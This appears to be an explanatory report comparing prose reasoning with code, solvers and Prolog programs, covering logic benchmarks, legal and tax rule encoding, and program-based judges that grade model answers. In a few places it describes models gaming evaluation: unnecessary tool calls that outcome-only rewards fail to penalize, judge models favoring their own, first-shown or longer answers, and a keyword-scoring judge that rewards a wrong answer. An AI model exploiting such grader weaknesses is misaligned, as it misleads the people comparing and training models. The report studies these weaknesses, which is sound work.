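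### When formalization is the hard part

He and Wang's results with GPT-4o illustrate both parts of this account. In a zebra puzzle, the model uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, with which pet, and so on. The clues are explicit, but solving a large puzzle means trying possibilities and backtracking when they fail. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the hard puzzles by reasoning in prose and 62.1% by writing Python for a solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying every clue.

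On EntailmentBank, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from everyday statements of fact. The chains of reasoning are short, but some of the rules are implicit in the meanings of the words. Accuracy fell from 81.8% with prose to 27.4% when GPT-4o translated the statements into Prolog. The solver could use only the rules that GPT-4o wrote down, and in an example from He and Wang, GPT-4o left out a rule that any reader would have supplied.

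Accuracy also depends on how the model formalizes the problem. GPT-4o scored 62.1% on the hard puzzles when given one example that turned each sentence into a matching line of code. Without the example, it tended to write a procedure for solving the puzzle instead of stating the clues, and scored 26.5%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models reason much better in prose. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 on three standard sets of logic problems. Each model had one attempt, either reasoning to an answer or translating the problem into formal logic for a solver. Adding the solver changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. On the set of puzzles about ordering objects, all four did slightly worse with the solver.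 Earlier researchers had reported gains of about 12 points with GPT-4 on two of these sets.

These benchmarks left little room for a large gain because prose answers already scored between 96% and 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore generated harder problems with longer chains of deduction. On problems of up to five steps, the two methods scored about the same, both above 90%. The solver led by about 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. To clean up the new problems, the researchers had discarded any where a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. That probably removed some problems that models find difficult in prose, so the solver's real lead may be larger.

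The solver method also lost accuracy as the chains got longer, which the simple account above leaves out. A longer problem has more facts and rules to translate, so $f$ falls too. For example, the models sometimes defined the same concept twice under different names, and the solver could not connect them. When they reasoned in prose, the models instead misread a premise or applied a rule wrongly.

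Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, isolated the effect of length in another way. They built hidden formulas out of zeros and ones and asked models to recover them one term at a time. At each step, the model got all the earlier terms, correctly solved, and a new batch of examples. It had to cancel out the effect of the earlier terms and identify the next one. The model had all the information it needed, and an ordinary program can do the job quickly. But accuracy on the next term collapsed as the number of earlier terms grew, sooner in smaller models but also in frontier models. When the models could write and run code, their accuracy did not collapse.

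This experiment didn't require models to interpret anything ambiguous, so it provides little evidence about grant applications. But it suggests that prose reasoning still breaks down on long exact calculations, even in strong models. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, report a similar weakness on logic problems with many interacting constraints. Training the models to call a solver over several turns substantially improves their results.

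### Mixing prose and code

A model can use code for part of an answer and write the rest directly. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let models alternate between prose and Python for up to ten turns. In one task, the model had to write a four-sentence paragraph whose sentences ended with given words. It drafted the paragraph itself, which would have been hard to do with a program. It then ran code to check the endings, which takes only a few lines of Python, found a mistake and corrected it.

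The CodeAdapt method also gives the model two examples of its own successful work. The model first makes six attempts at each of five practice problems. The system then tries the better attempts as examples on the other practice problems and keeps the two that help most. This requires no further training.

Zhang and colleagues compared reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, with ordinary language models using CodeAdapt. The table gives average scores over eight tasks for three of their four model pairs.

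| Ordinary model | On its own | With code, no examples | With CodeAdapt | Matching reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 47.3 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 49.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 63.8 |

For the first two models, the examples added more than access to code did. Without examples, code lowered Qwen's average score slightly and its scores on some tasks sharply. Its score for correcting typos fell from 75.1 to 48.4, and its score on Countdown, a number game, fell from 94.7 to 37.9. With CodeAdapt, Qwen recovered most of these losses but still did a little worse than it had without code. So an interpreter helps only if the model can use it well for the task.

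The reasoning models still did much better on some problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, DeepSeek R1 scored 70.6 and DeepSeek V3 with CodeAdapt only 40.0. Competition problems often depend on finding an idea that makes the calculation short, and code can't supply that idea. Zhang and colleagues compared models that had code with models that had more training in reasoning, so we can't tell from their results how well a model would do with both.

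In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) ran seven models with and without a code interpreter on competition problems selected so that Python would help but wouldn't be enough. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 points and GPT-5 gained 4.4, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3.

The written solutions were slightly worse with code, even among those with correct final answers. They left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% without code. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solutions written without code 52.4% of the time. The differences are small, and for Claude Opus 4 the judge preferred the solutions written with code. The typical fault was to replace an argument with a search. A model asked for the smallest possible value of something might try many cases in Python and report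 the smallest it found. That value may be correct, but the search doesn't prove that nothing smaller exists. The more accurate system could therefore be worse for an overseer who wants a reason as well as an answer.

### How well models choose for themselves

A model with an interpreter usually decides when to use it. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, found that GPT-4o chose badly on multiplication. It multiplied short numbers correctly in text and very long ones correctly with code, but for lengths in between it often answered in text and got the answer wrong. The weaker models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote code for anything slightly difficult and made no mistakes.

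Telling a model to use code doesn't always improve accuracy, because the program may do only the easy part of the task. In Game 24, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals 24. A good program tries every combination. But when GPT-4o-mini got 1, 4, 6 and 12, it guessed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1) and wrote a program that only checked the guess, which comes to 13. The model still had to do the whole search itself. When Chen and colleagues instructed models to answer this game in code, they often got programs like this, and the models did no better than in text and sometimes worse. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) similarly attributes many failures to choosing the wrong kind of program, such as using Python as a calculator when the problem needs a full algorithm.

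Newer models are still poor at choosing when to use tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each GSM8K problem eight times without tools, and called a problem easy for a model if the model got it right at least half the time. They then let the models use tools freely.

| Model | Easy, no tools | Easy, with tools | Hard, no tools | Hard, with tools |
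|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 23.4% | 68.5% |

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the problems. If a model solves a problem about half the time, a lucky run puts that problem in the easy group and an unlucky run puts it in the hard group. A second test without tools would therefore also have shown some decline on easy problems and some improvement on hard ones. But luck probably doesn't explain changes as large as Gemini's.

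The sorting also doesn't explain how often the models used tools. Six leading models averaged 0.53 calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one, so they barely distinguished between problems that needed a tool and those that didn't. Zeng and colleagues think training is partly responsible. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, an unnecessary call doesn't reduce its reward. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by more than 60% in two models with no loss of accuracy.

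Asking a model to think before it decides whether to call a tool doesn't reliably help. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), this prevents some unnecessary calls but also some calls that hard problems need. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it repeatedly wrote that it would call a tool but didn't produce a valid call.

Strong models may also run code to check an answer they have already reached. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python to confirm what it had worked out in its reasoning. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but the program isn't a faithful explanation of the answer, which came from direct judgment.

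### Whether agreement is a sign of being right

When an office can't be sure its model chose the right method, it helps to know which answers to doubt. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2024) compared how well calibrated models were when they reasoned in prose and when they wrote programs. They asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence in an answer by the share of attempts that produced it.

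They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose all ten attempts agree on 80 of 100 grant applications, and 76 of those 80 answers are right. On the other 20, six of the ten attempts agree, and half the answers are right. The error is 0.8 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.06.

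Kabra and colleagues tested four models on five kinds of problem. Programs had the lower error in 15 of the 20 combinations, including all ten with OpenAI models but only five of the ten with Meta's LLaMA models. The largest improvement came when GPT-3.5 counted objects in a list, where the error fell from 0.38 to 0.03. Programs were better calibrated with the OpenAI models even after the researchers allowed for their higher accuracy, but the researchers found no such effect with the LLaMA models.

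One likely reason is that an interpreter adds no errors of its own. If ten programs give different answers, the model must have formalized the question in different ways, so the disagreement is a useful warning. Ten attempts in prose can follow the same correct plan and still disagree because of arithmetic mistakes. The office could have the system abstain whenever the programs disagree and pass the application to a caseworker.

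These models are now several generations old. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer but very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which was asked to state its confidence directly. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems that it got wrong with every method, its average confidence was 97% without tools, 91% when prompted to use Python, and 89% after being trained to use it. Web search instead made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

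Python made the model less overconfident, but its confidence was still 89% on answers that were all wrong. Prompting it to use Python lowered its accuracy on these problems from 63.4% to 48.6%, while training raised it to 77.0%. So an office can't treat the use of code as a sign that an answer is reliable.

Nor can agreement between programs reveal a mistake that they all share, such as counting every loan from a relative as income.

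## Turning written rules into programs

A program can run without errors and still apply the wrong rule, so someone has to check whether the code matches the written rule. Tax and eligibility law is a good place to study this because the rules are already written down and officials have applied them to many real cases.

In 1986, Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a hand-written Prolog program that encoded the British Nationality Act 1981. In Prolog, a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) credits that work with showing that a program could faithfully represent legislation, including its exemptions and overrides. A language model can now draft such a program from the text of the law. This takes much less work, but it is unclear who will notice if the draft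 is wrong.

### One hundred tax cases

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compared direct judgment with programs on 100 invented tax cases. The cases came from SARA, a test set based on nine sections of the US federal tax code. SARA's creators edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, and translated both them and the cases into Prolog by hand. An answer counted as right if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

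For direct judgment, a model read the nine sections and the facts of a case and calculated the tax itself. To answer through a program, the model read the same text but wrote the relevant rules and facts as a Prolog program, which an interpreter ran. If the program failed to return a properly formatted answer within 10 seconds, the system abstained and left the case to a tax professional. The model translated the law again for every taxpayer, so each program was used only once.

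The table shows results for two OpenAI models from 2025. The last column gives the expected cost of each method's mistakes and abstentions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, by program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, directly, if two attempts agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
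| GPT-5, by program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, by program, with hand-encoded law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

### What a wrong answer costs

The cost column is the lowest price at which a company could prepare returns without losing money if it paid for its system's mistakes. If $y$ is the tax someone owes and $\hat y$ is the system's answer, the cost of one return is

$$c = \begin{cases} \hat y - y & \text{if the answer is too high} \\ 0.2\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if it is too low by more than } \max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1\,y) \\ \$270 & \text{if the system abstains} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

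Suppose a taxpayer owes $20,000. An answer of $23,000 costs $3,000, the amount overpaid. An answer of $12,000 is $8,000 too low and costs $1,600, based on the 20% penalty in US law for substantial understatement. An answer of $18,000 costs nothing, because the shortfall is below $5,000. An abstention costs $270, the Internal Revenue Service's estimate of what an average American spends on filing a return.

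For o3, the program was better on every measure. GPT-5 got 23 fewer cases right with the program than by answering directly, but its expected cost was less than half as high because it made fewer mistakes and, above all, much cheaper ones. With the program, its 34 abstentions cost $9,180 in total and its 13 wrong answers cost about $3,090, or $238 each. When GPT-5 answered directly, its 24 wrong answers cost $29,911, or about $1,246 each.

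That advantage is less certain than it looks. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5's direct cost is $299 plus or minus $288, which suggests that a few very expensive errors account for most of that cost. Failed execution also did little to pick out the cases GPT-5 would get wrong, since the programs that returned an answer were right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for direct judgment. Asking GPT-5 directly twice, and abstaining if the answers differed, was right on 89% of the cases it answered. That method gave more right answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer abstentions than the programs, and cost more only because its nine remaining errors were so expensive.

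The comparison also depends on the cost assigned to an abstention. The IRS estimates that filing takes 13 hours and costs $270. If the cost of each abstention also included those hours, at $40 an hour, GPT-5's program would lose its entire advantage over direct judgment.

A system that abstains when its program fails can still give very wrong answers when the program runs. Programs by Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta, failed in 56 of the 100 cases, and errors in the rest brought the average cost to about $252,000 per return.

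### When people encode the law first

Jurayj and colleagues then gave the models the hand-written Prolog version of the tax code. The models no longer had to translate the law, only the facts of each case, which became the program's inputs. They could copy the style of the five most similar cases that people had already encoded.

GPT-5 now got 86 cases right and 9 wrong, and abstained on 5. The abstentions made up $13.50 of the expected cost of $15.78 per case, so the nine wrong answers cost about $25 each. Models without special training in long reasoning did particularly well at this narrower job. GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right and o3 got 81, while DeepSeek's ordinary model got 78 and its reasoning model only 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to imitate the steps Prolog would carry out anyway, rather than to translate text accurately into code.

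These scores don't show that the hand-written Prolog program states the law correctly, because the answers used for grading came from the same program the models were using. If it had misstated a section, a model that used it would have repeated the mistake and received full marks. That may not matter much with simplified, unambiguous sections, but real statutes leave more room for misreading.

### Programs that run and are wrong

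Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how easily someone can miss a bad translation of a rule into code. Wiles asked ChatGPT-4 to translate four English rules, ran the results, and asked for corrections until they looked right. Wiles accepted all four, but discovered while preparing the paper that three applied the wrong rule.

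One of the rules was that if a manager is obliged to do something, the manager's secretary must write it in a diary. After three attempts, the model produced code that works like this Python version:

```python
duties = ["attend meeting", "review reports", "conduct evaluation"]

def secretary_must_record(person, action):
    return action in duties
```

The function accepts a person's name but never uses it. It checks only whether the action is on the list. In one test, the model used Dave, who is not a manager, and the action "review reports". The model correctly wrote in a comment beside the test that Dave's secretary has no duty, but the code returned the opposite. Neither the model nor Wiles noticed the contradiction.

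Another rule required anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave a room, but the code required everyone to leave. Three of the four people in the tests did have to leave, so the results looked mostly right. The last faulty translation was supposed to check that a satellite stayed more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. It measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station would count as zero kilometers away.

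Ordinary code-checking software can flag an input that a function never uses, which would have exposed the mistake about secretaries. It wouldn't have caught the satellite mistake, because that code was well formed but measured the wrong distance. Catching that error required someone to think of a case where the two distances differ and know what the answer should be.

Four rules, one long session and a model from January 2024 are not enough to estimate how often this happens today. Current models surely make fewer of these mistakes. But Wiles had a strong interest in finding errors and only four short programs to check, and still missed three.

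### Exceptions to exceptions

Legal rules often have exceptions that have exceptions of their own. Simpson and colleagues tested language models on such rules. All three are affiliated with Aethis, a company that is developing a rule-based eligibility engine and piloting it in UK immigration work, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They have published their test cases and most of their results for others to check.

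One of their invented laws requires spacecraft crew to have a pilot's licence and at least 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. In code, the whole chain takes a few lines:

```python
def meets_flight_rule(age, orbital, hours, licence):
    standard = hours >= 500 and licence
    age_exemption = age >= 60 and not orbital
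    veteran = hours >= 1000
    return standard or age_exemption or veteran
```

Under the spacecraft law, a 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies as a veteran. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 correctly accepted them every time. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions about the law correctly. Simpson and colleagues repeated the other seven ten times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong. Telling it to consider every exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but made it wrongly accept 20 people.

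A second run of the test in April used the same prompt and model names, and nobody had announced a change to any of the models, but their scores changed. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of 68 right. On questions about an insurance policy, GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 correct in March to all 58 in April, and it also answered 16 new questions correctly. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60 on the spacecraft questions.

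Chance could explain a difference of two questions, but probably not the change in Opus 4.6, which had consistently failed the same seven questions. Measurement errors may have contributed. Simpson and colleagues had earlier published a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 that rose to 64% when they fixed a fault in their test software. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 because they couldn't reproduce it. Still, an office that tested a model in March and relied on it in April could have been using something different without knowing it.

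The April results weakened the company's original case because the best models had caught up with its engine on these tests. Simpson and colleagues now put more weight on stability, since an update to a model can't change a stored program. But an office could also prevent silent updates by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

The engine's perfect score is much less informative. The correct answers came from the company's encoding of the rules, and the engine ran that same encoding. A perfect score therefore shows that the engine carries out its code, as an ordinary interpreter would.

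Simpson and colleagues ran a more independent test on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. A language model, usually Sonnet 4.6, read each case and filled in the engine's inputs. The model and engine together got 94.8% of 949 cases right. They did best on tasks with several separate conditions. On hearsay, for example, they got 45 of 47 cases right, while Sonnet judging directly got 35. But the researchers had picked three of the nine tasks, including hearsay, because they suited the engine. On the six tasks they drew at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was small and not statistically significant.

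### A status that depends on the date

Answers from people who didn't write a program help show whether it states a rule correctly. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found such answers in the annual reports of Korean companies. Korean law gives tax, financing and procurement benefits to small and medium-sized firms, and listed companies must state each year whether they belong to this category. Bae wrote a program for the legal definition and compared its answers with 10,901 of these statements, made by 1,677 companies for the fiscal years 2015 to 2023.

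The main text of the law defines which firms qualify by limits on revenue and assets. In 2015 the government replaced older limits based on staff and capital, but it let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 31, 2018. This exception is in an addendum, so a program based only on the definition would wrongly classify many of these firms as no longer qualifying in 2017.

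The same thing could happen in the grant office. Suppose it lowers the savings limit from $16,000 to $10,000 in January but lets families who already receive the grant keep the old limit for a year. The family with $12,000 in savings would still qualify if it already had the grant. A programmer who looked up the current limit and changed one number would cut that family off.

In Bae's data, a program without the addendum matched 83% to 86% of the companies' statements in each year from 2015 to 2017. Adding the addendum raised this to between 89% and 90%. The revenue limits made less difference than the addendum. When Bae applied the 2025 limits to every earlier year, the share of statements that the size test matched rose only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

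The addendum is also ambiguous about the grace period. Firms that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for three more years. The addendum denies this grace period to the firms it protects, but is unclear about whether the denial lasts only until March 2018 or is permanent. Bae found no court or ministry that had decided the question. The program had to give an answer for April 2018, so Bae chose the permanent reading.

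The two readings give different results for 189 of the companies' statements, and 130 of those fit the reading Bae chose. This is useful evidence but doesn't settle what the law means. Companies can misread a law or copy last year's sentence, and many of the 59 statements that fit the other reading seem to be copies. But a company that says it no longer qualifies is giving up benefits, so it has probably thought about it. The split between the two readings was close until Bae corrected errors in how software had read the reports.

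### Why the author's own answers flatter a program

Bae then had four language models write programs from different selections of the law. When given the relevant provisions and addenda, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that matched Bae's own program in 98.9% of cases but matched the companies' statements in only 89.0%. Researchers who had only their own program for comparison would have reported 98.9%.

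Much of that gap comes from missing facts, such as who owns a company, rather than from misread law. Comparing the programs with each other is more informative. When Gemini received only the three main provisions, its programs matched Bae's in 96.8% of cases, 2.1 percentage points lower than with the fuller selection. Measured against the companies' statements, the fuller selection did better by only 0.6 points.

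Some shrinkage is unavoidable. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the author's program matches the records, and $a$ the share in which a model's program matches the author's. With yes-or-no answers, the model's program matches the records if it agrees with the author where the author is right, or disagrees where the author is wrong. If its disagreements have nothing to do with the author's mistakes, it matches the records in a share

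$$k = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

and the gap between two models' programs becomes

$$k_1 - k_2 = (a_1 - a_2)(2p - 1)$$

Bae's program matched 89.1% of the statements, so $2p-1$ is about 0.78, and a lead of 2.1 points should shrink to about 1.6, but it shrank to 0.6. The extra provisions seem to have helped the model partly by leading it to the same conclusions as Bae, including some that the records contradict. Bae chose this comparison after seeing most of the results, so this explanation is a hypothesis for later research to test. In the comparison Bae planned in advance, no selection of the law was reliably better across all four models.

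A program can also give the right answers for the wrong reason. One that Gemini wrote without seeing the addendum gave the protected firms the ordinary three-year grace period. Its answers for those firms matched the correct results under the addendum through fiscal year 2017 and then diverged. Tests that used only cases through 2017 would have missed the error.

### One phrase, two amounts

Encoding a law can expose a problem in the law. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, study an example that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky found in the US tax code. The tax code lets people who sell their home keep part of the profit tax-free, usually up to $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple.

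A man has lived in his own house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell a year later because her job has moved. They meet some but not all of the conditions for the exemption. For couples like this, the statute reduces one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", without making clear which one applies. The couple can exclude $500,000 on one reading and $375,000 on the other, his full $250,000 plus half of hers.

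A person giving informal advice might never notice the conflict, but a programmer has to write code that returns one amount. Yadamsuren and colleagues encoded both readings in Prolog, and the program flagged the facts on which the readings differ. When asked directly to find the inconsistency, GPT-4o found it with only one of three prompting strategies. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers already knew where the problem was when they built the program.

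Encoding a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice its ambiguity. A programmer who sees only one reading will encode that one, and the code will look just as certain. Bae cites a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant. Having a second programmer encode the rule independently may therefore detect ambiguity better than carefully reviewing the first programmer's code.

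Sometimes the answer is outside the statute. The Treasury later issued a regulation adopting the reading that gives $375,000. A model that encodes the statute without the regulation could produce either amount, and nothing in the statute would show that one was wrong.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Simpson and colleagues argue that a stored program moves uncertainty from individual decisions to the writing of the rule. When people store a program, they choose an interpretation of the rule once, can have experts test it, and know when anyone changes it.

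The Korean addendum supports this argument. Bae had to choose between two readings, could state the choice in a sentence, and could count the 189 statements it affected. If a model had judged each company directly, it might have used both readings without anyone knowing.

But the argument assumes that reviewers find the mistakes, and Wiles still accepted the code after reviewing it. Tests help only if the people writing them know the right answers, and Bae's results show how misleading those answers can be when the same person also writes the program. The strongest check in any of these studies was a large set of decisions by other people, which an office encoding a new rule won't have.

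Some uncertainty also remains when a model has to extract the facts that the program uses. In the main tests by Simpson and colleagues, the facts were supplied as structured entries, such as an age and a number of flight hours. In the LegalBench tests, a model had to extract the facts from text, and where a rule had only one condition, that extraction was nearly the whole decision. If the model's developer updates it, the facts it extracts can change, and so can the final answer, even if the program stays the same.

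### Standards that resist encoding

Many laws deliberately use words such as "reasonable" or "adequate" because lawmakers can't list the right answers in advance and want someone to judge each case. Texts vary greatly in how much they leave to judgment. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract individual rules from policy documents and judge whether each could be tested objectively as pass or fail. By this measure, 86% of the rules from the US health privacy regulation were testable, but only 33% of those from Articles 8 to 15 of the European Union's AI Act were. The extraction and the ratings were both partly a model's opinion, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference is large.

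Bae gives a German example of decisions that depend on such a standard. Hospitals may perform certain operations only if they do enough of them each year. For hospitals below the minimum, insurers' decisions could depend on whether there were "justified substantial doubts". Over the four years Bae studied, the share of these hospitals that received permission anyway rose from 34% to 64%. A program could compare the number of operations with the minimum, but no fixed threshold could have reproduced the insurers' decisions.

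Some systems turn a law into code that uses a model to answer questions about each case. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) uses GPT-5 to translate each provision into a condition for when it applies, a condition for complying with it, and any effects on other provisions. For each case, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers a checklist of questions about who did what, when and where, and it can answer that the record doesn't contain the information. The code combines these answers.

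In one example, a Korean agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A model judging directly found that the agency had complied, because it had published the details. The system that used a checklist checked whether the agency had published them in June 2020, and correctly reported a violation.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 406 real decisions by Korea's privacy regulator. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. Their system scored 55 out of 100, compared with 29 for the same small model judging directly. On cases under the AI Act, it scored 91 against 46. The Korean result is the better guide to real use, because the correct answers came from a regulator that had no part in writing the code. The improvement is large, but a company couldn't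 rely on a system that scores 55 to find out whether it was breaking the law.

The system answered 82.7% of SARA's yes-or-no tax questions correctly, and GPT-5 on its own answered 78.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system had GPT-5 review and revise its own code before use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this review shows only that the code is a well-formed procedure, and that the code may not preserve the law's meaning. Increasing the review from 10 rounds to 14 lowered the score on the Korean cases by 16 points.

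The checklist also leaves the open-ended judgments to the model. In another Korean case, the question was whether an organization had told people about a data breach "without delay". It notified them soon after getting an investigation's results, but the police had told it about the breach four months earlier. A question about timing led the system to the earlier date. Someone still has to decide how long a delay is acceptable, and whether waiting for an investigation can ever justify one.

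A programmer can avoid such questions by replacing the standard with a number. For a loan between relatives, the US Social Security Administration asks whether the repayment plan is feasible. The grant office's program could instead require repayments of at most 10% of income. That would treat every family alike, but it would reject a loan that a family with low rent could easily repay and accept one that a family with high medical bills could not. An agency may reasonably accept those mistakes in exchange for a simpler rule. But that would be a new rule, so the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make rules, not to the person or model writing the code.

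## Programs that grade other models' answers

"Helpful" and "clear" are as hard to put into code as "reasonable" and "adequate". AI developers need millions of decisions about which answers are helpful and clear, far more than people could make, so they have language models do much of the grading. These grades are a form of oversight, and a wrong one can mislead the people comparing models or teach a model to behave badly.

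### How a model judge works

In direct judgment, a model judge usually gets a prompt with a question and two answers, and picks the better one. It can also score a single answer, or go through a list of written criteria (a rubric) and decide which ones the answer meets.

Developers use the grades to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can use a judge's choices to train a reward model, which learns to predict those choices and then grades answers with less compute. Companies also use model judges to moderate content and check quality, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

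### What sways a model judge

A fair judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed a range of judges pairs of answers in both orders. On average, the judges gave consistent verdicts in 60% of the English comparisons and 73% of the Urdu ones. They favored the answer shown first in every language and on every criterion.

Judges can also favor longer answers. When people rated two answers as equally good but the judge chose one, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers much more than people did, while the small model Phi-4-mini favored them slightly less than people did.

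Judges also tend to prefer their own answers to other models' answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers this especially worrying because it can directly undermine comparisons between models. This bias is hard to measure, though. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. Researchers need an independent rating of the same answers to distinguish bias from a real difference in quality.

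Having the model compare each pair of answers in both orders deals with position bias but doubles the number of comparisons. It doesn't address the other two biases, because reordering the answers doesn't change properties such as their length.

### How PAJAMA writes its judges

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed having a model write down its way of judging as a program, which then grades every answer. They called their system PAJAMA. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, describe a newer version that works like this:

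1. The researchers give Claude Opus 4.6 one of ten criteria, such as relevance or completeness, and ten example comparisons. Claude writes a Python function that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. They collect 80 such programs and discard near copies.
2. Each program scores both answers in a pair. It votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are too close.
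3. The system tests the programs on up to 500 comparisons with known answers. It drops any that do worse than chance and keeps the best, which left between 8 and 21 programs per dataset.
4. It combines the votes into a probability that the first answer is better, giving more weight to programs that seem more accurate.
5. If the probability is close to 50%, the system can pass the pair to a model judge.

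In the fourth step, the system estimates each program's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. If programs with quite different criteria often agree, their grades probably reflect quality. But the grades might all reflect length instead, and the system would then give those programs too much weight.

### An answer that a program misjudges

Here is an invented judging program for answers to questions about the grant:

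```python
def judge(question, answer):
    text = answer.lower()
    score = 0
    if "because" in text or "therefore" in text:
        score += 2      # gives a reason
    if any(c.isdigit() for c in text):
        score += 2      # is specific
    if 20 <= len(text.split()) <= 150:
        score += 1      # is a reasonable length
    return score
```

The first test resembles one of the 2025 criteria, which treated words such as "therefore" as a sign of good structure. Suppose someone asks, "Can a family with $17,000 in savings get the grant?" One model answers, "No. Savings that high rule a family out, whatever its income." This is correct but scores 0. Another answers, "Yes. The family has savings of $17,000, which is below the limit of $30,000, and therefore it should qualify for the grant this year." This answer scores 5, even though it confuses the savings limit with the income limit.

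Adding a program for relevance might not help. If it counted the words that the question and answer share, it would also score the wrong answer higher, because that answer repeats more of the question. To grade these answers correctly, a program would need the grant rule and a way to identify what each answer claims.

### Accuracy and cost

On 17,594 comparisons from five datasets, PAJAMA's programs chose the right answer 78.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card, was right 87.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 87.7% of the time. The programs were about 50 times as fast as Qwen2.5-14B.

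| Dataset | Who decided the right answers | PAJAMA's programs | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
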